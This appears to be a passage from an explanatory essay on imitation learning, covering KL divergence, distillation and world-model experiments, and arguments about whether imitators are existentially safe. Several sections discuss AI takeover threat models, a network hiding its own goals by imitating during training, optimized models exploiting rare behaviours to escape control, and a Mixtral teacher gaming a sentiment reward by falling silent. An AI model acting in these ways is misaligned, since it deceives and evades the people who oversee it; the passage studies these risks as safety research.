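If KL constrains the representation so little, a student trained on KL might lose information that its teacher's last layer contained. Nielsen and colleagues tested this by training some students to minimize KL and others to minimize the difference between their logits and the teacher's. They used three data sets: a synthetic one (seven classes arranged in spirals), CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) and SUB (generated images of birds). The table compares the KL students with students that minimized the absolute difference in logits. Students that minimized the squared difference had similar results.

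| Data set | KL from teacher, KL student | KL from teacher, logit student | Linear similarity, KL student | Linear similarity, logit student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.046 | 0.006 | 0.58 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.29 | 1.33 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| SUB | 0.645 | 0.151 | 0.42 | 0.99 |

Each image in SUB is also labelled with one of 33 attributes, such as breast colour or beak shape. The researchers trained the teacher so that a linear formula could predict both the species and the attribute from its last layer. They then trained the students only on the teacher's outputs for the 33 species, and checked whether a linear probe could still recover the attribute.

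The KL students named the species correctly 93 per cent of the time, slightly more often than their teacher. But a probe recovered the attribute from their last layer only 5.5 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for guessing, 92 per cent for the teacher, and 75 and 72 per cent for the two kinds of logit student. The teacher's logits for unlikely species carried information about the attribute, and the KL loss penalized the students little for failing to reproduce it.

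On the synthetic data and on SUB, the logit students also had a lower KL than the students trained to minimize KL. Student and teacher had the same architecture in both cases, so a KL of zero was possible, but the KL students hadn't got as close to it. Some of the logit students' gain in similarity may therefore come from matching the teacher's outputs better, and the experiments can't show how much.

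On CIFAR-100, the logit students' representations were much more similar to the teacher's than the KL students' were, even though the KLs were nearly equal, so the choice of loss evidently matters. But a KL of about 1.3 nats is far from a close match. The best evidence that ordinary training can produce a fairly small KL with a different representation is the KL student in the synthetic experiment, which had a KL of 0.046 nats and a representational similarity of 0.58 to its teacher. Nobody has yet run the comparison on large language models.

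Copying every logit can also waste the student's capacity. If the teacher's probabilities for unlikely answers are mostly noise, a student trained to match logits has to reproduce that noise, while one trained to minimize KL divergence can ignore it.

### Accurate predictions without a coherent model of the domain

Most people who ask about a network's mechanism usually want to know whether it has learned the structure that generates its data, such as the map behind a set of driving directions, rather than how its last layer works, even though that layer is the easiest to analyse. Researchers call such a structure a world model, and they can test for it without examining the network's internals, by checking whether the model's answers are consistent with one another.

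Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, explain why ordinary prediction tests can miss a bad world model. One example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which two players drop discs until the board is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of one seventh suggests a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, even though it does not track the board. If the players choose at random among the open columns, its probabilities are exactly right until the first column fills up.

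Their main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan. They turned rides into sequences of directions on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and trained transformers to predict the next direction. Some models learned from shortest routes and others from random walks. Nearly 100 per cent of the models' top predictions were legal turns. A linear probe on the last layer also identified the current intersection with 91 per cent accuracy for the model trained on shortest routes and 99 per cent for the one trained on random walks.

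They then checked for consistency. If two different routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations should be possible from there. The compression score measures how well a model respects this rule, and a model with the true map would score 1. They also tested how the models coped with detours, by sometimes replacing the model's choice with a random legal turn:

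| Training data | Compression score | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes with 1% detours | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

Without detours, 97 per cent of the first model's routes were the shortest possible, so it might well have seemed to have a map. Vafa and colleagues tried to draw that map from routes that the models generated. Even for the model trained on random walks, the result had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. When they instead used correct routes from the true map, corrupted at the model's error rate, the result was much closer to the real map, so occasional errors alone didn't explain the strange streets.

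A model with exact predictions would not have this kind of incoherence. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered the whole map if, after every sequence, it allows exactly the legal next directions. As with the last layer, this guarantee doesn't hold when the match is only close.

The model trained on shortest routes failed on detours partly because they put it in situations its training data had never covered, which is the problem of changed queries again. The model trained on random walks handled detours almost perfectly, even though its compression score was only 0.50. An incoherent map therefore doesn't always cause failures in use, at least when the training data are varied enough.

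Language models can show the same pattern in ordinary text. Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 puzzles about how three people were seated, and it solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, GPT-4 often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, for a compression score of 0.21.

#### Planets without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that predicts orbits has found the law of gravity. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean no error.

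They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. They used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find what law its predictions followed. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The search found a different, wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. When the researchers instead trained a model on the true masses, positions and velocities, the search recovered Newton's law every time.

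Part of the transformer's task may have been nearly impossible. Newton's formula includes the planet's mass, but that mass barely affects the planet's path around a much heavier sun, so the positions contain little information about it. Distance, however, can be calculated directly from the positions, and three of the five formulas left it out.

The result also depends on further training, so it shows which regularities the model uses on a new task. The network may have contained other information that it didn't use. The test is still the relevant one for someone who hopes that a good copy will generalize to new tasks as its target would.

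Experiments with the board game Othello suggest that such models instead learn mainly what they need to predict what comes next. Vafa and colleagues took a model trained to predict moves and trained it further to reconstruct the board. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently had the same legal moves as the right one. The original training had required the model to distinguish positions only as far as the next move depended on them. Across five kinds of network, models were more likely to treat two different boards alike if the boards had the same legal moves.

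### Do wider networks converge on the same representation?

The constructed pairs show that networks with matching outputs can differ internally, but training is more likely to produce some networks than others. If large networks tend to learn similar representations, a copy may resemble its target internally even though the loss doesn't require it.

Several studies support this. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018) found that wider networks converge to more similar solutions than narrow ones, and that networks that generalize are more alike than networks that memorize. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) confirmed the effect of width with a different measure, and found that similarity levels off at fewer channels in early layers than in later ones. In experiments by Roeder and colleagues, linear similarity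 rose with the amount of training data and with the number of hidden units, which they increased from 64 to 8,192.

Nielsen and colleagues saw the same trend in small classifiers, which they trained from twenty random starting points at each width from 16 to 256. Wider networks had output distributions closer to one another, by a measure that, unlike KL, limits how different the representations can be. Their representations were also more alike, and the similarity varied less between pairs of networks.

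In 2024 Huh and colleagues made a much broader claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared picture of the world, even when one model handles images and another handles text.

Width can also produce meaningless similarity scores. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that several common measures give a positive score to unrelated representations, and that this score grows with the number of coordinates relative to the number of inputs. Deeper networks are also more likely to get a high score by luck, because researchers often compare every pair of layers and report the highest score.

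To correct for both effects, they shuffled one model's inputs to remove any real correspondence, repeated the whole analysis many times, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with matching text. For linear CKA, a measure based on similarities between all pairs of inputs, the correlation between the score and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45.

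The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a measure based only on which inputs are neighbours. This measure finds each input's ten nearest neighbours in both models and counts how many the two sets share. Two unrelated models would share about 1 per cent, whatever their width. So capable models increasingly agree on which inputs are similar, but Gröger and colleagues found no such agreement on the distances between inputs.

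Some of the earlier evidence still holds after the correction. When Roeder and colleagues varied the number of hidden units, they kept the compared representation at 64 coordinates, and Nielsen and colleagues kept theirs at two. Wider hidden layers therefore couldn't inflate those scores in the way Gröger and colleagues describe. But these were small experiments on simple tasks, so they are weaker evidence about large models.

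Gröger and colleagues concluded that convergence is local. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes this because the earlier comparison changed two things at once. The local measure depended only on which inputs were related, while the global ones also depended on distances or similarities. The 2026 paper therefore introduces a global measure that compares only which inputs are related. For each model, it connects all the inputs into a single network with the shortest possible total length of links, then counts the links that the two models' networks share.

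After the same correction, agreement on these links also rose with capability. Requiring the lengths of the shared links to match as well lowered agreement and flattened the trend, both for near neighbours and for the global network. The pattern of relations therefore seems to converge much more than the exact geometry at both scales.

This makes it less likely that a large, well-trained copy has a last layer as unrelated to its target's as in the permuted pairs, where the neighbours changed. But two networks can have the same neighbours and compute them differently. Both could place trucks next to automobiles, one because the vehicles have wheels and the other because they usually appear on roads. The networks would agree on ordinary photographs but might disagree about a truck on a ship.

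## Do these limits undermine the case that imitation is safe?

These limits weaken the case that imitation is safe but don't defeat it. A small divergence is good evidence that an imitator won't often do things its target never does. It is poor evidence about very rare acts and situations nobody has recorded, and a catastrophe could easily involve both. The evidence is weaker still if developers train another system that benefits from the imitator's errors.

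### The argument from indistinguishability

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that an advanced model trained to imitate people would very probably not take total control of humanity and then cause or allow its extinction. No human has gained such control, and very few would accept extinction if they had it, so an imitator that did both would be easy to tell from a person. Training makes the model harder to tell from people, and an advanced model will probably be nearly indistinguishable from them.

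They contrast imitators with reinforcement learning agents that make long-term plans, because developers train those agents to be competent rather than to resemble people. Seizing control might earn such an agent more reward, but it would never make an imitator's prediction of a person more accurate.

The argument works well for frequent deviations. Suppose the imitator does something in a fraction f of its answers that the target never does. Its forward KL is then at least f, by the earlier limits on a single behaviour. Each recorded answer from the target is also 1/(1 − f) times as likely under an otherwise identical imitator without the deviation. If f is 1 per cent, a thousand recorded answers favour that imitator by about 23,000 to 1. Testers who can recognize the deviation would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it within 300 of the deviating imitator's answers.

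For rare deviations, the pressure almost disappears:

| Rate of the deviation | Cost in loss per answer (nats) | Target answers needed to favour the better imitator by 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 | about 690 |
| 1 in a million | 0.000001 | 6.9 million |
| 1 in a billion | 0.000000001 | 6.9 billion |

A system that gives a billion answers a day would produce even the last deviation about once a day. The training data contain only the target's answers, so the disastrous act never appears in them. Its only effect on the model's fit to those data is that the model gives ordinary answers very slightly less probability. People would easily recognize the act once it happened, but that doesn't make it easy to identify the model beforehand.

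Still, random errors are unlikely to produce a takeover, which would require many coordinated steps. If an imitator made the wrong kind of move independently in 1 per cent of steps, the chance of 100 such moves in a row would be 1 in 10²⁰⁰. The danger comes from a deviation that persists once it starts, as when the imitator occasionally switches to a different distribution, and a critic has to explain why training would produce that kind of deviation.

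Cohen and Hutter examine six such explanations and reject them all. According to one, part of the network could have goals of its own, imitate people during training to avoid being changed, and pursue its goals later. They reply that this part would contribute only its approval of the imitation during training. A constant could supply the same approval, so further training should gradually remove that part. They concede that this argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on the network's architecture. The KL bounds can't show whether a network has hidden goals, because a network with them and one without them could have the same loss on every training query.

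### How exact must the copy be?

Yudkowsky and Christiano debated this question in connection with iterated amplification. Yudkowsky accepts that an exact copy of a trustworthy person would be just as trustworthy, but asks how quickly that assurance fades as the copy gets worse. The answer depends on the kind of error. A copy that is slightly less intelligent but otherwise the same is probably fine. But a copy that readers can't distinguish from the person could still have any harmful property they can't detect. For example, it might write a program that solves a Rubik's cube and also makes the computer's memory emit phone signals.

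Yudkowsky also thinks imitating someone closely is harder than outperforming them. It is easier to build a Go program that beats a historical master than one whose play a scholar can't distinguish from the master's. A machine that could imitate a person in every respect would need all of the person's abilities as well as its own. Developers might therefore have to build something dangerously capable before they could build a good imitator.

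In one of Yudkowsky's calculations, which matches the second row of the table, a large organization exchanges a quadrillion messages, and corrupting any one of a billion of them would cause harm. A dishonest predictor then only has to move about a millionth of its probability to harmful messages. Favouring an honest predictor by 1,000 to 1 would take about seven million samples. Each sample is a day of somebody's thinking, so this amounts to about 19,000 years of work. Christiano's best guess was that, under plausible assumptions, a cleverer method would need only a fixed number of samples for each bad predictor.

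Christiano agrees that perfect imitation isn't realistic, and his plan doesn't rely on it. A more capable overseer would inspect the imitator's reasoning for harmful side effects, and other techniques would be used to search for situations where it would behave badly. The imitator would still make many mistakes, but ideally these would make it less competent without giving it harmful aims. KL divergence doesn't distinguish errors that reduce competence from errors that produce harmful aims, so the plan needs other evidence.

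Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, describes how a nearly correct copy of a person could be dangerous. People make decisions partly by planning, so a good imitator will probably learn an imperfect version of their planning process. A person might plan only so far ahead, or stop wanting more of something after a point. If the copy lacked those limits, it might seek power as a means to its goals. Krueger is unsure how much this matters, and notes that the mistakes may be harmless and that developers could restrict the kinds of model they use.

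Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to fit all its data, and nobody in the data plans by first taking over the world. If a small change would turn the unlimited planner into a better model of people, training will probably make that change.

Their reply is convincing where the data contain decisions that depend on the limit. Suppose one in 1,000 recorded decisions does, and for each of those the limited planner gives the recorded choice a probability of one, while the unlimited planner gives it one half. The unlimited planner's loss is higher by only 0.0007 nats per decision, but over a million decisions the difference adds up to 693 nats, which is overwhelming evidence for the limited planner. If no recorded decision depends on the limit, the two planners have the same loss, and which one the developers get depends on which is easier for training to find.

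### Situations that nobody has recorded

The premise that no human has ever taken total control has a similar gap, which Matthew Barnett raised in a forum discussion after Grilo (2024) shared Cohen and Hutter's paper. No human has had the ability to take total control, so we have no data on what people would do with it. The query "what would you do with power over everyone?" therefore has a real answer but no samples.

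Grilo answered that people usually gain power gradually and want extra resources less as they get richer, so a good imitator would stop well short of total control. Grilo was also confident that the vast majority of people wouldn't choose extinction even if they had the power. Barnett largely agreed about extinction but pointed out that the claim is an extrapolation, and expected that well over 1 per cent of people would take $10 trillion without broad consent if they could. Like Grilo, Barnett thinks imitation is probably safe, but mainly because imitators won't have such extreme powers.

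Safety also depends on whom the model imitates. Geoffrey Miller objected in the same discussion that some people do want humanity to die out. If one in a million of the people imitated would do something terrible in a given situation, a perfect imitator would do it one time in a million. Choosing trustworthy people to imitate can reduce this risk, but imitating the same people more accurately can't.

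### A limit on the total error

One kind of imitator keeps learning indefinitely by Bayes' rule and has a guaranteed limit on its total error over all time. This limit doesn't depend on a query distribution.

The imitator starts with a list of possible models of the target and gives each a prior weight, with the weights adding up to 1. It predicts with the weighted average of the models, and updates the weights whenever it sees a real answer from the target. Write Pᵢ for the models, wᵢ for their prior weights, and w for the weight of the true model P. The imitator's probability for a sequence of answers is

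Q(y₁…yₙ) = Σ wᵢ Pᵢ(y₁…yₙ) ≥ w P(y₁…yₙ),

because a sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them. Dividing and taking logarithms gives

ln [P(y₁…yₙ) / Q(y₁…yₙ)] ≤ ln(1/w)

for every possible sequence. The average of the left-hand side over the target's answers is the forward KL for the whole sequence, so this KL is at most ln(1/w) too. By the chain rule, it is also the sum of the expected KLs for the individual answers. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* gives this bound. The number of answers n doesn't appear on the right, so the limit covers the imitator's whole future. It holds even if an adversary chooses the queries, provided that the target then answers each one and the imitator learns from the reply.

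Suppose the true model is a program of 1,000 bits, with a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The total KL is then at most 693 nats, which averages less than a millionth of a nat per answer over a billion answers. The expected number of answers with a divergence of 1 nat or more is also at most 693. *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* reaches similar conclusions for other measures of distance. If the target always gives the same answer to a query, the imitator can give that answer a probability of one half or less at most 1,000 times, once per bit of the program.

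A realistic model of a person would probably be much longer. If it took a billion bits, the limit would rise to 693 million nats, or an average of 0.69 nats per answer over a billion answers, which is a weak guarantee.

The bound also doesn't limit when the errors occur. Suppose the imitator gives half its weight to the true model and half to a rival that behaves identically until the billionth query, where it does something disastrous. The earlier answers can't change these weights because both models predict them equally well. At the billionth query, the imitator therefore does the disastrous thing with probability one half. The total KL is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, exactly as the bound allows, and all of it comes from that one answer.

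The errors can even grow over time. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a case with many rival models, each of which disagrees with the true model on a different step. Suppose the target is deterministic, and the true model and 1,000 rivals start with equal weight. The imitator then rules out one rival per step. The error on the first step is only 0.001 nats, because just one of the 1,001 models disagrees. The error is largest on the last step, at 0.69 nats, because only the true model and one rival remain. The total over all 1,000 steps is ln 1,001, or 6.9 nats.

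*Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) proves a version of the limit that holds with high probability instead of on average. It also constructs upper bounds on the current error. An imitator could use these bounds to recognize when it doesn't know the answer and hand the risky queries back to the target, which would help with timing.

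### Optimizing against the copy

So far the imitator has only sampled its own answers. Developers often then train a language model for high reward, with a KL penalty that keeps it close to the model they started from. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this starting model is usually an imitator of human text, so the penalty measures divergence from the imitator rather than from the people it imitates.

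Let P be the people, Q their imitator and R the model after optimization. Imitation makes D(P||Q) small, and the penalty keeps D(R||Q) small. For safety, the developers want D(R||P) to be small too, but the first two don't guarantee this. Suppose people never do a certain act, while Q does it 1 per cent of the time and otherwise matches P, and R is the same as Q. Then D(P||Q) is about 0.01 nats and D(R||Q) is zero, but D(R||P) is infinite.

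Optimization can also make a rare behaviour common. If the imitator shows some behaviour with probability q, a model that always shows it but otherwise keeps the imitator's relative probabilities has a KL divergence of ln(1/q) from the imitator. A divergence of 20 nats is therefore enough for the model to always show any behaviour that the imitator shows at least about twice in a billion samples. Dropping a behaviour that rare lowers the imitator's loss by only about two billionths of a nat, so training does almost nothing to remove a weakness that optimization can exploit with a moderate KL divergence.

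#### Why more data may not help

An ideal Bayesian imitator has to keep many such behaviours possible. In the theorem that Cohen and colleagues prove, the imitator considers every computable model of the people and gives each a weight of 2 to the minus the length of its program in bits. This method, called Solomonoff induction, is a mathematical ideal that no computer can carry out exactly. The proof has four steps:

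1. Choose an event that has never happened before, such as the date reaching a certain round number.
2. For each program in the mixture, write a variant that behaves identically until the event and then pursues the reward almost optimally. If the extra instructions take Δ bits, the variant has at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight.
3. Until the event happens, a program and its variant make the same predictions, so no data can change the ratio of their weights.
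4. When the event happens, at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight is on pursuing the reward. A model that does so has a KL from the imitator of at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, for the rest of its run.

If the extra instructions took 100 bits, a lifetime budget of 69 nats would be enough. Their length depends on how simply the reward, the event and the target reward level can be described, and it includes a constant for the search procedure. It doesn't depend on how the people behave, so it would be the same even if they would never do anything of the kind.

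More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet occurred. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Until such an event occurs, the optimized model can copy the imitator and keep its whole KL budget available for when one does.

The theorem shows that a policy can get high reward within a fairly small KL budget. Whether that is dangerous depends on the reward. Cohen and colleagues assume that the reward is imperfect and that near-maximal reward would involve something like escaping human control. They acknowledge that Solomonoff induction is unrealistic, but argue that if ideally careful reasoning has this problem, anyone whose models are becoming more careful should worry. A real network could give high-reward behaviours more weight than the ideal imitator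 does, or much less.

Replacing KL with total variation would weaken the guarantee. If the developers allow a total variation distance of 0.01, the optimized model can take the highest-reward action 1 per cent of the time, even if the people being imitated would never take it and the imitator copies them perfectly. A finite D(R||Q) at least rules out any action to which the imitator gives zero probability.

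#### A teacher that stops talking

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. One copy played a student and another played a teacher. They trained the teacher by reinforcement learning, and its reward was how positive an automatic sentiment classifier rated the student's replies. They limited the teacher's total KL divergence from the original Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation.

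With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also gave empty replies, which the classifier scored as neutral, for half the maximum reward. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more empty replies into the conversation. The first few silences used up most of the budget. After that, the original model also assigned a high probability to further silence, so continuing added almost no KL divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same less reliably.

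GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and rated the original model's teaching above the 20-nat teacher's in 89 per cent of cases and above the 10-nat teacher's in 85 per cent. When Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversation but kept the total KL budget the same, the average KL per token fell, yet the share of empty replies stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20. A per-token limit can therefore give a misleading impression of how far behaviour can change.

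The authors doubt that even one real teaching conversation in 22,000, the rate that corresponds to 10 nats, would go like this. If they are right, the trained teacher is further from real conversations than from their imitator. But they couldn't inspect the data, and web text may contain more broken or blank transcripts than expected. They also did only seven training runs and discarded one because the teacher had learned too little. The experiment doesn't test whether optimal behaviour is simple because it is optimal, since silence is simple for other reasons. It does show that an optimized model can incur a KL divergence once, when it enters a simple pattern, and then add little by staying there.

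### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with one that gives an act a high probability only if every plausible model of the person does. They take the method from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. At each step, the imitator does the following:

1. It ranks its models of the person by their current weight, and keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it. The developers choose the small number α.
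2. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability, and asks the person to choose with whatever probability is left over.

Suppose there are two actions, and the two remaining models give them probabilities of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5). The imitator takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, which is 0.5 for the first and 0.3 for the second, and asks for help the other 20 per cent of the time. If either model gives a disastrous action zero probability, the imitator never takes it on its own.

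If the true model is among those that remain, the imitator's probability for an action is never higher than the person's. Replacing the person's probability P with a smaller one can only increase the log ratio ln(R/P), so a KL penalty towards this imitator is at least as strict as one towards the person. The true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, so setting α to w/100 gives 99 per cent confidence.

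#### What it assumes and what it costs

The method needs the true model of the person to be on the list. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit that this is often unrealistic, since any computational model of a person will differ from the person somewhere. The developers also have to choose α without knowing w. If they set α too high, the imitator may discard the true model, and if they set α very low, the imitator will ask for help more often. The main safety results also assume that the world responds to an action the same way whether the person or the imitator chose it.

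How often the imitator asks is hard to predict. Writing θ for the probability of asking at each step and |A| for the number of possible actions, they prove that

expected sum of θ³ over all time ≤ |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³.

The probability of asking must therefore shrink, but the bound still allows infinitely many requests. If θ fell as 1/√t, for example, the sum of its cubes would be finite while the expected number of requests grew without limit.

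The bound is also enormous in practice. In a toy example, an imitator with about half a million models of a human adviser recommends restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency. With α = 10⁻¹⁴ and equal starting weights on all the models, the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. In 20 simulations, the imitator asked for help only 487 times on average, out of roughly 12,300 requests for a recommendation, and no client left. These results are encouraging, but the imitator's models included the true adviser and all had the same simple form.

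Another theorem limits how likely a bad event can become when the imitator takes over from the person. The limit approaches zero as the probability of the event with the person in control approaches zero, but only slowly. With two actions, w = 10⁻⁶ and α = 10⁻⁸, the limit is uninformative unless that probability is below about e to the minus 36 billion. The theorem is therefore mainly useful for things the person would never do.

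Nobody knows how to run this method with a large language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble might approximate the set of plausible models, but they are reluctant to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible. The image-labelling experiment described earlier supports their caution, because its eight networks made the same mistakes and so rarely disagreed. An imitator that asks for help only when its models disagree would have missed those errors.

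In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) replace the list of models with an assumption about similarity. Their agent can measure how alike two situations are and apply what it learns in one to similar ones. It asks a mentor when a situation is unlike any it has seen. They prove that its average shortfall from the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks both go to zero over time, even if some mistakes are irreversible.

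The guaranteed average shortfall shrinks slowly when situations differ in many ways. With n dimensions, the total shortfall over T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). In ten dimensions, the agent would need about four million times as many steps to halve the guaranteed average. The agent also needs a measure of similarity that marks dangerous situations as unfamiliar, but a dangerous situation can look ordinary in every respect the measure captures.

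Both methods need a person who is available and knows what to do. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, notes that such a mentor can be too expensive or impractical at scale, and instead studies an agent that declines to act in unfamiliar situations. Declining works only where doing nothing is safe. A surgical robot could safely decline an unfamiliar operation before the first incision, but not halfway through.
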